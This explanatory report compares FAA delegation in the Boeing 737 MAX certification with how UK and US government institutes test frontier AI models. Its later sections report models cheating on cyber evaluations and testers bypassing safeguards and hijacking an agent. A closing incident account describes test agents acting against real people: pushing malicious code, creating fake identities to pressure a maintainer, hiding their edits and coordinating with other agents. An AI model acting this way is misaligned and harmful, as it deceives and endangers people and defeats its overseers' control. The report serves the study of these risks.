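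Boeing's procedures also discouraged unit members from calling the FAA. Members first had to try to resolve any question or difficulty within the unit. They could contact the agency directly only to understand a documented FAA method of showing compliance, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. A member who had a vague worry about MCAS but no specific question about a method had no easy way to raise it with the FAA.

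### Separating the causes

Boeing wanted MCAS to attract little attention because of commercial pressure. The MAX competed with the Airbus A320neo, and Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to it without simulator training. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA demanded that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the possible cost was between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

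The pressure to limit costs and pilot training affected the design as well as the paperwork. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading to check against the measured one, as Boeing had done on the 787. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have triggered simulator training. Boeing would have had the same incentives if government employees had made every finding, but delegation extended the pressure to people who were supposed to represent the FAA.

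The false assumption that pilots would reliably stop MCAS within four seconds is a more direct cause. If they had, both aircraft would probably have landed, even though relying on a single sensor was poor engineering. Boeing made the assumption, ignored its own evidence against it, and then left MCAS out of the manual, where a description might have helped crews respond. But the four-second figure came from the FAA's guidance, so an FAA engineer reviewing the same calculation might easily have approved it.

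It is harder to say how much of the communication failure was concealment. The 2013 minutes show that Boeing intended to play MCAS down, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a "culture of concealment". But Teal's ignorance suggests that information was also getting lost inside Boeing. In another example, a cockpit alert meant to warn crews when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet, because of a software error that Boeing had missed in testing.

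The fault began as a mistake, which Boeing discovered in August 2017. A unit member then agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing concealed the fault from the FAA and the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The safety rules didn't require the alert, but it was part of the approved design, so every aircraft should have had a working one.

Weak staffing limited what the FAA could do about any of this. Its Boeing oversight office had 45people, compared with about 1,500 in Boeing's ODA. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they had to supervise the ODA as well as make the findings that the FAA had not delegated. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and some of these staff were new to the work. The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people use and misuse machines, which was the expertise most needed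 to review MCAS.

The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Keeping more of the certification work inside government would not have solved that problem.

Delegation was a contributing cause. It meant the FAA didn't review the safety documents that might have led someone there to ask why a single sensor could move the stabiliser. It also let the FAA believe that qualified people were watching MCAS on its behalf. Some were, but they didn't tell the FAA what they knew.

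### The defence of delegation

Defenders of delegation can point out that by 2019 the United States had gone more than ten years with only one passenger death on its airlines, and that manufacturers' employees had done most of the checking throughout. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Department reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should continue to delegate. In May, the FAA published a plan to address the issues the committee had raised, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

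The Republican leaders of the House transportation committee and its aviation subcommittee also defended the process, saying in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The committee's Democratic staff argued that this compliance showed the system was fundamentally flawed, because an aircraft could meet the rules and still crash twice in five months.

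The good record is strong evidence that delegation works for most of an airliner, but weaker evidence that it works for new software that can move a major control surface by itself, because such software is a small part of the work behind that record. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA didn't ensure its staff were independent enough. A system can have this weakness for years without an accident if most designs are familiar and most engineers are careful.

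The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that, with adequate FAA engagement and oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself ...". It also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. These statements are compatible because the MAX didn't have adequate FAA engagement. But the review says delegation is safe only if the FAA has enough experienced staff to supervise it, which is a demanding condition because the FAA delegates partly for lack of staff.

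The record of foreign regulators is a better argument in defence of delegation. EASA and Canada's regulator had reviewed parts of Boeing's development process before the crashes, and they didn't prevent the faulty design from entering service either. EASA had recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of combined failures, but Boeing kept it as an internal document. Even regulators with no stake in Boeing's ODA struggled to find a problem that was missing from the documents Boeing gave them.

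### What would FAA testing have caught?

Even if the FAA had reviewed the MCAS documents itself rather than delegating them, it might have missed the danger. Its engineers would have read an outdated safety assessment that treated MCAS as a high-speed function and assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. To recognize the danger, they would have needed to know that MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly and had become stronger at low speed.

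With those facts, the FAA could have tried a false sensor reading in a simulator and exposed the fault. Once it knew there was something to test, the FAA wouldn't have needed a brilliant test pilot or an unusual failure, since Boeing's 2012 session had already produced a "catastrophic" result with the earlier design.

The usual test method might still have hidden the problem. In its guidance, the FAA told test pilots to wait three seconds after recognising certain failures before responding. A test pilot who knows which failure is coming, waits three seconds and then responds correctly will almost automatically confirm the four-second assumption. The test needed ordinary airline crews who didn't know what was coming and who faced all the other warnings a failed sensor would cause.

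Another required test, which checked that the MAX remained controllable with its stabiliser out of position, was too gentle. Testers used a displacement of 0.6 units, based on three seconds of movement at the 0.2 degrees per second of the pilots' electric trim. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 0.8 units in three seconds. In the accidents, MCAS acted repeatedly and moved the stabiliser much further than that.

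After crews cut power to the stabiliser, they had to move it with a hand-operated wheel, which became harder to turn as the aircraft went faster and the stabiliser moved further out of position. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the wheel when the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried it in 2019. A government pilot who practised the recovery there could have wrongly concluded that it was easy.

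Companies can also influence tests that the regulator runs itself. During the MAX's recertification, the FAA was making the MCAS findings itself instead of delegating them, but Senate Commerce Committee investigators reported that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Having a government employee fly the test is therefore not enough. The FAA also has to choose the failure, keep the crew from knowing about it in advance, and get the design information from people who can talk to the agency without asking their managers first.

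## Supervising delegated staff after the 737 MAX

In December 2020, 21 months after the second MAX crash, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Company employees still make findings for the FAA, but the Act gave the agency more say over who is chosen, protected the employees' right to talk to the agency, and limited the work it can delegate to them. The FAA has since had to decide how far to trust Boeing employees in this role to check finished aircraft and judge new designs.

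### What the 2020 Act changed

In 2020 the Act removed a rule that required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation later showed that safety required a limit, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The rule had become law on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. It came too late to affect the MAX's certification, but it would have made it harder for the FAA to keep work for itself on the next airliner.

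Since 1 January 2022, new unit members have needed the FAA's approval. Under the U.S. Code, the agency has 30 days to decide. It considers the candidate's technical skill, knowledge of the rules, enforcement record and "good moral character", which it also requires of airline pilots. It can withdraw its approval at any time, and the courts can't review that decision. If the FAA rejects a candidate who has started work provisionally, it has to review every decision the candidate made in the meantime.

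Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 people, so the FAA probably can't check much beyond their qualifications, which don't show whether an engineer will resist pressure to sign something.

The Act also bars the company and the FAA from forbidding contact between unit members and FAA staff, so Boeing's old limits on calling the agency would now be illegal. But this right only helps someone who already thinks a problem is worth raising.

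The ban on interference is narrow. It applies to supervisors at airliner manufacturers, who can face a civil penalty. Congress (2020) defines interference as either "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, or giving a unit member other duties that conflict with the delegated work. A smaller pay rise with no explanation would probably not count. The member must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA.

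If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA can delegate the findings or the review of the safety assessment only after it has checked and accepted the assumptions about how people will behave. Routine tasks are exempt. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to check Boeing's four-second assumption on the MAX, though it might still have accepted it.

The disclosure duties are probably the most useful part of the Act, because they don't depend on one person having the courage to speak up. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that changes the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and about any handling problem that would break the rules if software didn't correct it. MCAS nearly fits the second description. The manufacturer must also hand over the safety assessments for such systems and report any later change that would materially alter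 what it has told the agency. The FAA must reassess each system at several points during certification to see whether it has become novel.

A company that knowingly breaks these duties faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, far less than Boeing stood to lose on its Southwest contract. The FAA's power to refuse the certificate is a much bigger threat.

| Rule | What it might have changed on the MAX | Status |
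|---|---|---|
| The FAA approves each new unit member | Probably little, since qualifications weren't the main problem | In force since 1 January 2022 |
| Nobody can forbid contact with the FAA | A worried unit member could have called the agency | In force |
| Supervisors can't interfere | Little, unless the pressure was blatant | In force |
| The FAA checks human-factors assumptions before delegating critical features | FAA staff would have had to examine the four-second assumption | In force |
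| The manufacturer discloses safety-critical information | Boeing would have had to report the 2016 redesign | In force |

The FAA was slow to carry out some of the Act. According to AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform*, acting FAA head Billy Nolen said just over 60% of the requirements were in place, and senators complained about delays to a review of the FAA's own workforce. The Act also required the FAA to convene an expert panel on Boeing within 30 days, but the agency didn't appoint it until January 2023, about two years late.

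### What unit members told the expert panel

The law called for 24 panel members from NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines, other companies with ODAs and elsewhere. A finding needed the support of 10 members and a recommendation needed 18. The panel could enter Boeing's premises and read unredacted records. Five members were FAA employees, one of whom managed an FAA office responsible for Boeing. This was awkward because the panel ended up judging the FAA as well.

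The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had given a briefing beforehand, which may have made people more guarded.

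Boeing had already separated the management of the ODA from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and in 2022 it added an ombudsperson whom unit members could consult. The panel found that these changes reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that unit members could still face retaliation through their pay or the ranking that decides who is furloughed first.

Some engineering unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who influenced a member's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that member's work for the FAA. After raising concerns, some members noticed that their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. The Act's definition of interference is least likely to cover subtle pressure of this kind.

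Boeing had a confidential reporting system, Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers could end up investigating complaints made in their own reporting chain. Bonuses gave executives little extra reason to care about product safety, which determined only about 4% of the annual award for 2022.

The protections also led some unit members and design engineers to avoid discussing compliance with each other, because a heated conversation could look like interference. That is a loss if the unit member is the person best placed to warn a younger engineer early that a design won't pass.

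The panel didn't publish the share of interviewees who feared retaliation, so its findings can't be compared with Boeing's 2016 survey of unit members. The interviews are good evidence that retaliation was still possible and that some people worried about it, but they don't show how common it was. Boeing supplied no figures when the panel asked for data showing whether the reforms had worked.

Some of the problems came from the FAA. Its employees described cases in which their managers had overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the unit members by making agreements with Boeing without consulting either. Other FAA staff had asked unit members for information outside their delegated work, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers. Unit members may find it harder to work with colleagues who suspect them of being FAA informants.

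The FAA confirmed in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The panel had given Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, cut this to 90 days, according to a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee.

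The Act let the FAA limit, suspend or end Boeing's ODA after reading the panel's findings. Instead, the agency renewed it for three years from 1 June 2025. In its later statements about the renewal, the FAA didn't say how many of the 44 recommendations Boeing had completed.

### Boeing's authority over finished aircraft

Boeing kept its ODA throughout, but it lost the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for its main airliners. The FAA took over that job for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. From then on, a government inspector had to approve each of those aircraft before Boeing could deliver it.

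On 29 September 2025, Boeing's unit members and FAA inspectors began issuing the certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) expected this to free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends in quality.

On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates again from the following Monday. The FAA (2026) based this on eight months of "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the agency did. The arrangement had been running for nearly ten months by then, and the agency didn't explain which eight it had counted.

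### What the alternating weeks can prove

Having the FAA and Boeing alternate weeks was a sensible design, because both groups checked aircraft from the same factories during the same months. If Boeing had taken over all the checks in September and the FAA had compared the results with the previous year's, any difference might have come from better work in the factory.

The FAA hasn't published the number of aircraft or defined a "production quality finding". News coverage, including AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, didn't include either.

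The FAA's cap on MAX production gives a rough idea of the number. The cap rose from 38 a month to 47 over the year, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). Eight months at the higher rate would produce 376 aircraft, or 188 for each side. The true figure could be lower, because Boeing's authority covered only some aircraft, or somewhat higher, because the comparison included 787s and perhaps aircraft from storage.

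Suppose FAA inspectors miss a serious defect on 2% of aircraft and Boeing's unit members miss one on 4%. These rates are invented, but a doubling would certainly matter. Statisticians often want a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of aircraft needed in each group is then about:

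(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The first bracket comes from the chosen significance level and power, the second measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the gap between the two rates. At 47 a month, Boeing would need about four years to build that many MAXs for both groups.

With only 188 aircraft each, the FAA would miss defects on about four and Boeing on about eight. Chance could easily produce that gap, and the test would detect the difference only about one time in five. It would reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as miss rates of 2% and roughly 8%.

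Nobody can count missed defects without inspecting the aircraft a second time, and the FAA hasn't said whether anyone did. It may instead have counted the problems each side found, which would give it far more data. If inspectors found an average of five problems per aircraft, again an invented number, each side would have about 940 findings. The FAA could then probably detect if Boeing's count were about an eighth lower than its own, assuming the problems didn't cluster on a few bad aircraft. The comparison may therefore be decent evidence that Boeing's staff were as alert to ordinary faults as the FAA's, though not much evidence about rare, serious ones.

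Boeing also knew which weeks were assigned to it, and that getting its authority back depended on the results. This gave its unit members strong reason to be careful and its managers strong reason not to interfere with them. The FAA learned how Boeing's staff behave on probation, but they may behave differently three years later when the company is behind on deliveries.

Comparable results could also mean that government inspectors and Boeing's staff miss the same problems. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing had not issued a MAX airworthiness certificate since 2019, so a government inspector must have approved that aircraft. An inspector at the end of the production line can't see everything mechanics did weeks earlier.

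The best argument for the FAA's decision to restore Boeing's authority to sign certificates is that, if the final check catches little of what matters, government inspectors are more useful on the factory floor and it matters less who signs. The FAA can also take the authority back, as it did in 2019 and 2022. Restoring it was therefore reasonable, even though the published evidence doesn't establish that Boeing's checks are as good as the government's.

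The FAA could still get better evidence cheaply by letting Boeing's staff sign off on aircraft, reinspecting a random sample, and publishing the number of defects the staff had missed. Boeing wouldn't know in advance which aircraft the FAA would choose, so it couldn't save its best work for them.

### The MAX-7 and the judgement of new designs

None of this tests how well unit members judge a design. An inspector who compared either of the crashed MAXs with its approved drawings would have found MCAS built as Boeing intended, because the danger was in the design. A unit member judging a new design has to imagine how it could fail and how pilots would react.

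The FAA has relied much less on Boeing for that kind of work. On 3 August 2026, two weeks after Boeing regained its certificates, the agency approved the MAX-7, the smallest version of the MAX, after what it called almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) says it "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors, crew alerts and other novel or critical areas. Delegation had failed in these areas on the original MAX.

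The FAA also required Boeing to update the flight-control software and the system that alerts the crew before it would approve the aircraft. Boeing had to redesign the engine anti-ice system as well, because it could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

Every MAX in service must also have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall warnings within three years of the FAA's approval of the larger 737-10, according to PRIA's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops* (2025). The shutoff should be easier for pilots to use than the circuit breaker, which they could barely reach.

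"Significant work" is vague, and the FAA hasn't published the share of findings it kept, so outsiders can't compare the MAX-7 with the original MAX. The FAA also didn't identify in its statement who found the anti-ice problem. The approval shows that the FAA can delay a Boeing design for years, but it is weaker evidence that government reviewers notice problems that unit members miss.

The two decisions are reasonably consistent. The FAA returned a repetitive check with a clear standard to company staff and kept more of the work that depends on judgement. A regulator with too few staff should probably divide its work the same way and randomly re-inspect what it delegates.

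Direct review requires experienced staff, though, and the expert panel heard that such staff were leaving both the FAA's Boeing oversight and Boeing's own unit. It also requires managers who will support them. When a company formally appeals a certification decision, the Act requires a senior FAA official to give written reasons for the ruling, which others can then examine. An informal agreement between an FAA manager and Boeing might leave no such record, so the panel asked the FAA to require its managers to consult the oversight team before settling a dispute.

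## How government institutes test AI models

AISI and CAISI test models with their own staff, so they have no company delegates to supervise. But they have no published pass mark, so they have to decide what to measure and how hard to test the model.

AISI has said more than CAISI about how it works. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, covers most stages of a test. Parts of it describe plans rather than existing practice, and AISI's tests have become much larger since then.

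### From first notice to feedback

Pre-release testing begins when the developer tells the institute that a new model is coming. Neither institute appears to have a fixed minimum notice period. In 2024 AISI was considering testing mostly on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the one the developer planned to release. That would give testers more time, but AISI didn't yet know how similar the two versions had to be. Aviation mostly avoids this problem because its rules forbid changing the aircraft before an official test.

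The companies may also stop giving notice. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies were not going to let AISI test their new models in September 2026. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Three days later AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show that it got the model early, because it can test a released model like anyone else. If the reports are right, a legal duty to provide access would change more now than in July, when the AI minister told MPs that both companies were cooperating.

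AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. In 2024 it mainly tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they could affect society, whether they could act without human oversight, and how strong their safeguards were. For each risk, staff try to work out how the harm would happen and design the test around that. If the worry is that a beginner could carry out a cyberattack, the questions should read as though a beginner wrote them, since an expert's questions might already contain part of the answer.

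Before the model arrives, AISI writes the tasks, the scoring method and a draft of the report, including the kind of claims it expects to make. Research directors and outside advisers then review them. This form of scientific preregistration saves time in a short testing window and makes it harder for staff to change the criteria once they have seen the results. Staff leave the exact prompts and settings open because they have to experiment with the model to find out what works. Each developer and each pre-deployment test gets a code name, and only named staff have access.

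AISI also runs its tests on public models and compares the results with what people can do, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing, for example, whether the previous model scored 20% or 58%.

AISI's 2024 scheme had three levels of testing. Worrying or surprising results at one level would lead to the next.

| Level | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated questions and tasks on many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
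| Standard | Tailor prompts and attacks to the model, and explore some areas by hand | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Carry out full expert testing, sometimes with trials that compare people using the AI with people using ordinary tools such as internet search | Several weeks |

The light level is the weak point because if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody orders the deeper ones. AISI said it didn't yet know when light tests could replace deeper ones. Even the light tests take longer than the two days in the earlier example.

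After the runs, staff check the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, because a pass rate can understate or overstate the model's abilities. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but a broken tool caused 15 of the 40 failures, its pass rate on the remaining 85 tasks is 71%. For AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use, among other problems. Models can also pass by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

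AISI then reports back to the developer, ideally early enough for problems to be fixed before release. It doesn't reveal its full methods, and it wants guarantees that the developer won't log the tests, because the developer could train its next model on the questions. AISI also shares findings with national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In the US, NIST runs TRAINS, a task force of experts from across government through which evaluators give feedback.

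AISI said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a model as safe because the science was too new. A clean report means only that the testers found no serious problems in the time they had.

### What each kind of access shows

The simplest kind of access is ordinary queries through the same service customers use. If the model gives a tester working instructions for something dangerous, the public could probably get them too. A refusal is much weaker evidence that the public couldn't, because the model may still give the instructions in response to a cleverer prompt.

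To help testers distinguish what a model can't do from what it refuses to do, a developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses harmful requests, or switch off the filters around the model. Suppose the public version answers 5 of 100 dangerous questions and the helpful-only version answers 80. Testers then know that the model has most of the dangerous knowledge and that the safeguards provide almost all of the public's protection.

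Testers can learn more about a model's safeguards by watching them operate. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, programs that screen for attempts to misuse the model. It also shared the classifiers' scores, so testers could tell when an attack was close to succeeding. Testers find weaknesses faster with this kind of access, but it can make a system look easier to break than it would be for real attackers, who don't have the scores.

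Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A tester who can read this reasoning may notice that the model has recognised the test or plans to cheat, although it isn't always a faithful record. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave AISI the reasoning of its safety monitors, which is different from the reasoning of the model they monitor.

The deepest access is to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their queries, and can study its internal activity and retrain it. AISI can do this with open-weight models. In October 2026 it studied whether leaving dangerous data out of training makes open-weight protein models safer. It found that the filtering worked but might not survive further training, which ordinary queries alone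 could not have shown.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What the public can get from the product | Yes | Yes |
| Reduced safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, from several developers |
| Safeguard prototypes | Where the protection is weak before launch | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, from Anthropic |
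| Internal reasoning | Whether the model recognised the test or planned to cheat | Yes for OpenAI's monitors, unclear for models under test | Unknown |
| Weights of closed models | What happens inside the model, and how retraining changes it | Unknown | Unknown |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed model weights among the things it had given the institutes. AISI said in 2024 that it needed to be able to fine-tune models, which means training them further, but it isn't clear how often developers allow this. CAISI can test in classified settings, so it may have more access than the public record shows.

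### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too powerful for general release. AISI published its own test results on 13 April but didn't say when it had received the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the testing came before the announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged the results of five runs and allowed each up to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. This roughly limits how much computing each run can use.

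The second kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of the ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

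Ten attempts is a small sample. If each had the same chance of success, three successes could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The exact rate hardly matters to a security official, though, because even at 7%, an attacker who could try ten times would succeed at least once about half the time.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching those systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

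AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Solving Cooling Tower at all is better evidence that the newer version was more capable.

Both ranges were easier than a real target because they had no human defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

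### Why the result depends on the computing budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have had to report that no model could finish it.

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own, spends tokens on taking those steps, checking its work and recovering from mistakes. With a bigger budget it can also start again. The number of tokens it needs rises with the time a skilled person would need, roughly as

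tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0.

An AI model needs about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. AISI has found this pattern in cyber and software tasks but doesn't know how far it extends. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that worry governments most.

AISI often describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimated horizon of the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to 14, although the models hadn't changed. Someone who compared the two estimates without knowing the budgets could mistake the difference for a sevenfold improvement in the models.

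The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

A larger computing budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem greatest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Older models gained little because they tended to get stuck. AISI noted earlier in 2026 that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently. A limit that was reasonable in 2024 could therefore make a 2026 model look much less capable than it is.

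AISI now tests models with several computing budgets to find the point where more computing stops improving the score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving at 100 million tokens. An aircraft's stall speed, by contrast, doesn't depend on how much the FAA spends measuring it. A government AI institute with too little money can make a model look safer than it is by ending the test early.

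### Money and people

AISI is much better placed than CAISI to pay for long tests. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, about eight times the $10 million CAISI gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI has also lost staff and had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

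In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. ABC News reported that critics feared politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought the move could bring it more prominence and money. Both are possible, but the more immediate problem is that a small centre would lose three experienced people from its own offices.

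CAISI can do more than its budget suggests, because evaluators from other agencies can take part in its tests. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and AISI has tested more than 30 models, but these totals don't show how their workloads compare. One model can go through several evaluations, and an evaluation can be a few days of automated questions or months of expert attacks.

### Testing the same model together

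The two institutes can share the work of testing a model. In November 2024 they published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later one of OpenAI's o1.

When the testers gave the Anthropic model access to biology software, it matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The testers also got past its safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* called this a terrible combination. The concern is fair, but biologists interpret sequences every day for harmless reasons, and a good score doesn't show that the model could guide someone through every step of making a weapon. Earlier research had also found similar weaknesses in other systems' safeguards.

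Institutes that test a model jointly can use different methods. In the report on o1, NIST (2024) described a separate American method for the cyber tests, which used a set of challenges called Cybench and its own review of transcripts. Using different tasks helps because two institutes that run the same test can miss the same thing. European and American regulators had this problem with the 737 MAX, when they all reviewed the same data from Boeing.

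The partnership has at least partly survived CAISI's troubles. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was less capable of cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.

### A flaw fixed within one business day

In July 2025 the American centre, then called CAISI, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and a computer on the user's behalf. The centre's team found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time.

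A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where that person had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The testers had received early access to the product but found the flaws later, in the released version, so apparently no one had caught them before launch.

Government testers found a general method of getting harmful requests past Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic restructured the whole system instead of blocking that one method. Over the same summer, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. The two teams met roughly once a week while OpenAI made changes and AISI attacked the new version.

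These accounts come mostly from the companies, which had an incentive to choose cases that ended well, though NIST confirmed that the joint work led to concrete security improvements. The cases are good evidence that voluntary testing can get results quickly, at least when the developer wants the problem fixed. By contrast, Boeing's aircraft were grounded for 20 months before the FAA approved the repair to MCAS. But safeguards are the easy part of an AI system to change, and a one-day fix is much less likely if testers find that the model itself has a dangerous capability.

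### When agents under test acted against real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Some of the AI agents it was testing had been taking action against real people and organisations on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

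In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

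The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the institute admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on a person being careful.

None of the agents broke out of the test environment. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do at their best. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

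Some commentators suspected that this incident and similar ones at the developers were stunts to advertise powerful models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe of AISI, which sells no models and published its own mistakes in a 35-page technical report.

There had been warnings before the incident. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a staff member's identity. AISI's finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations came out a week before the incident.

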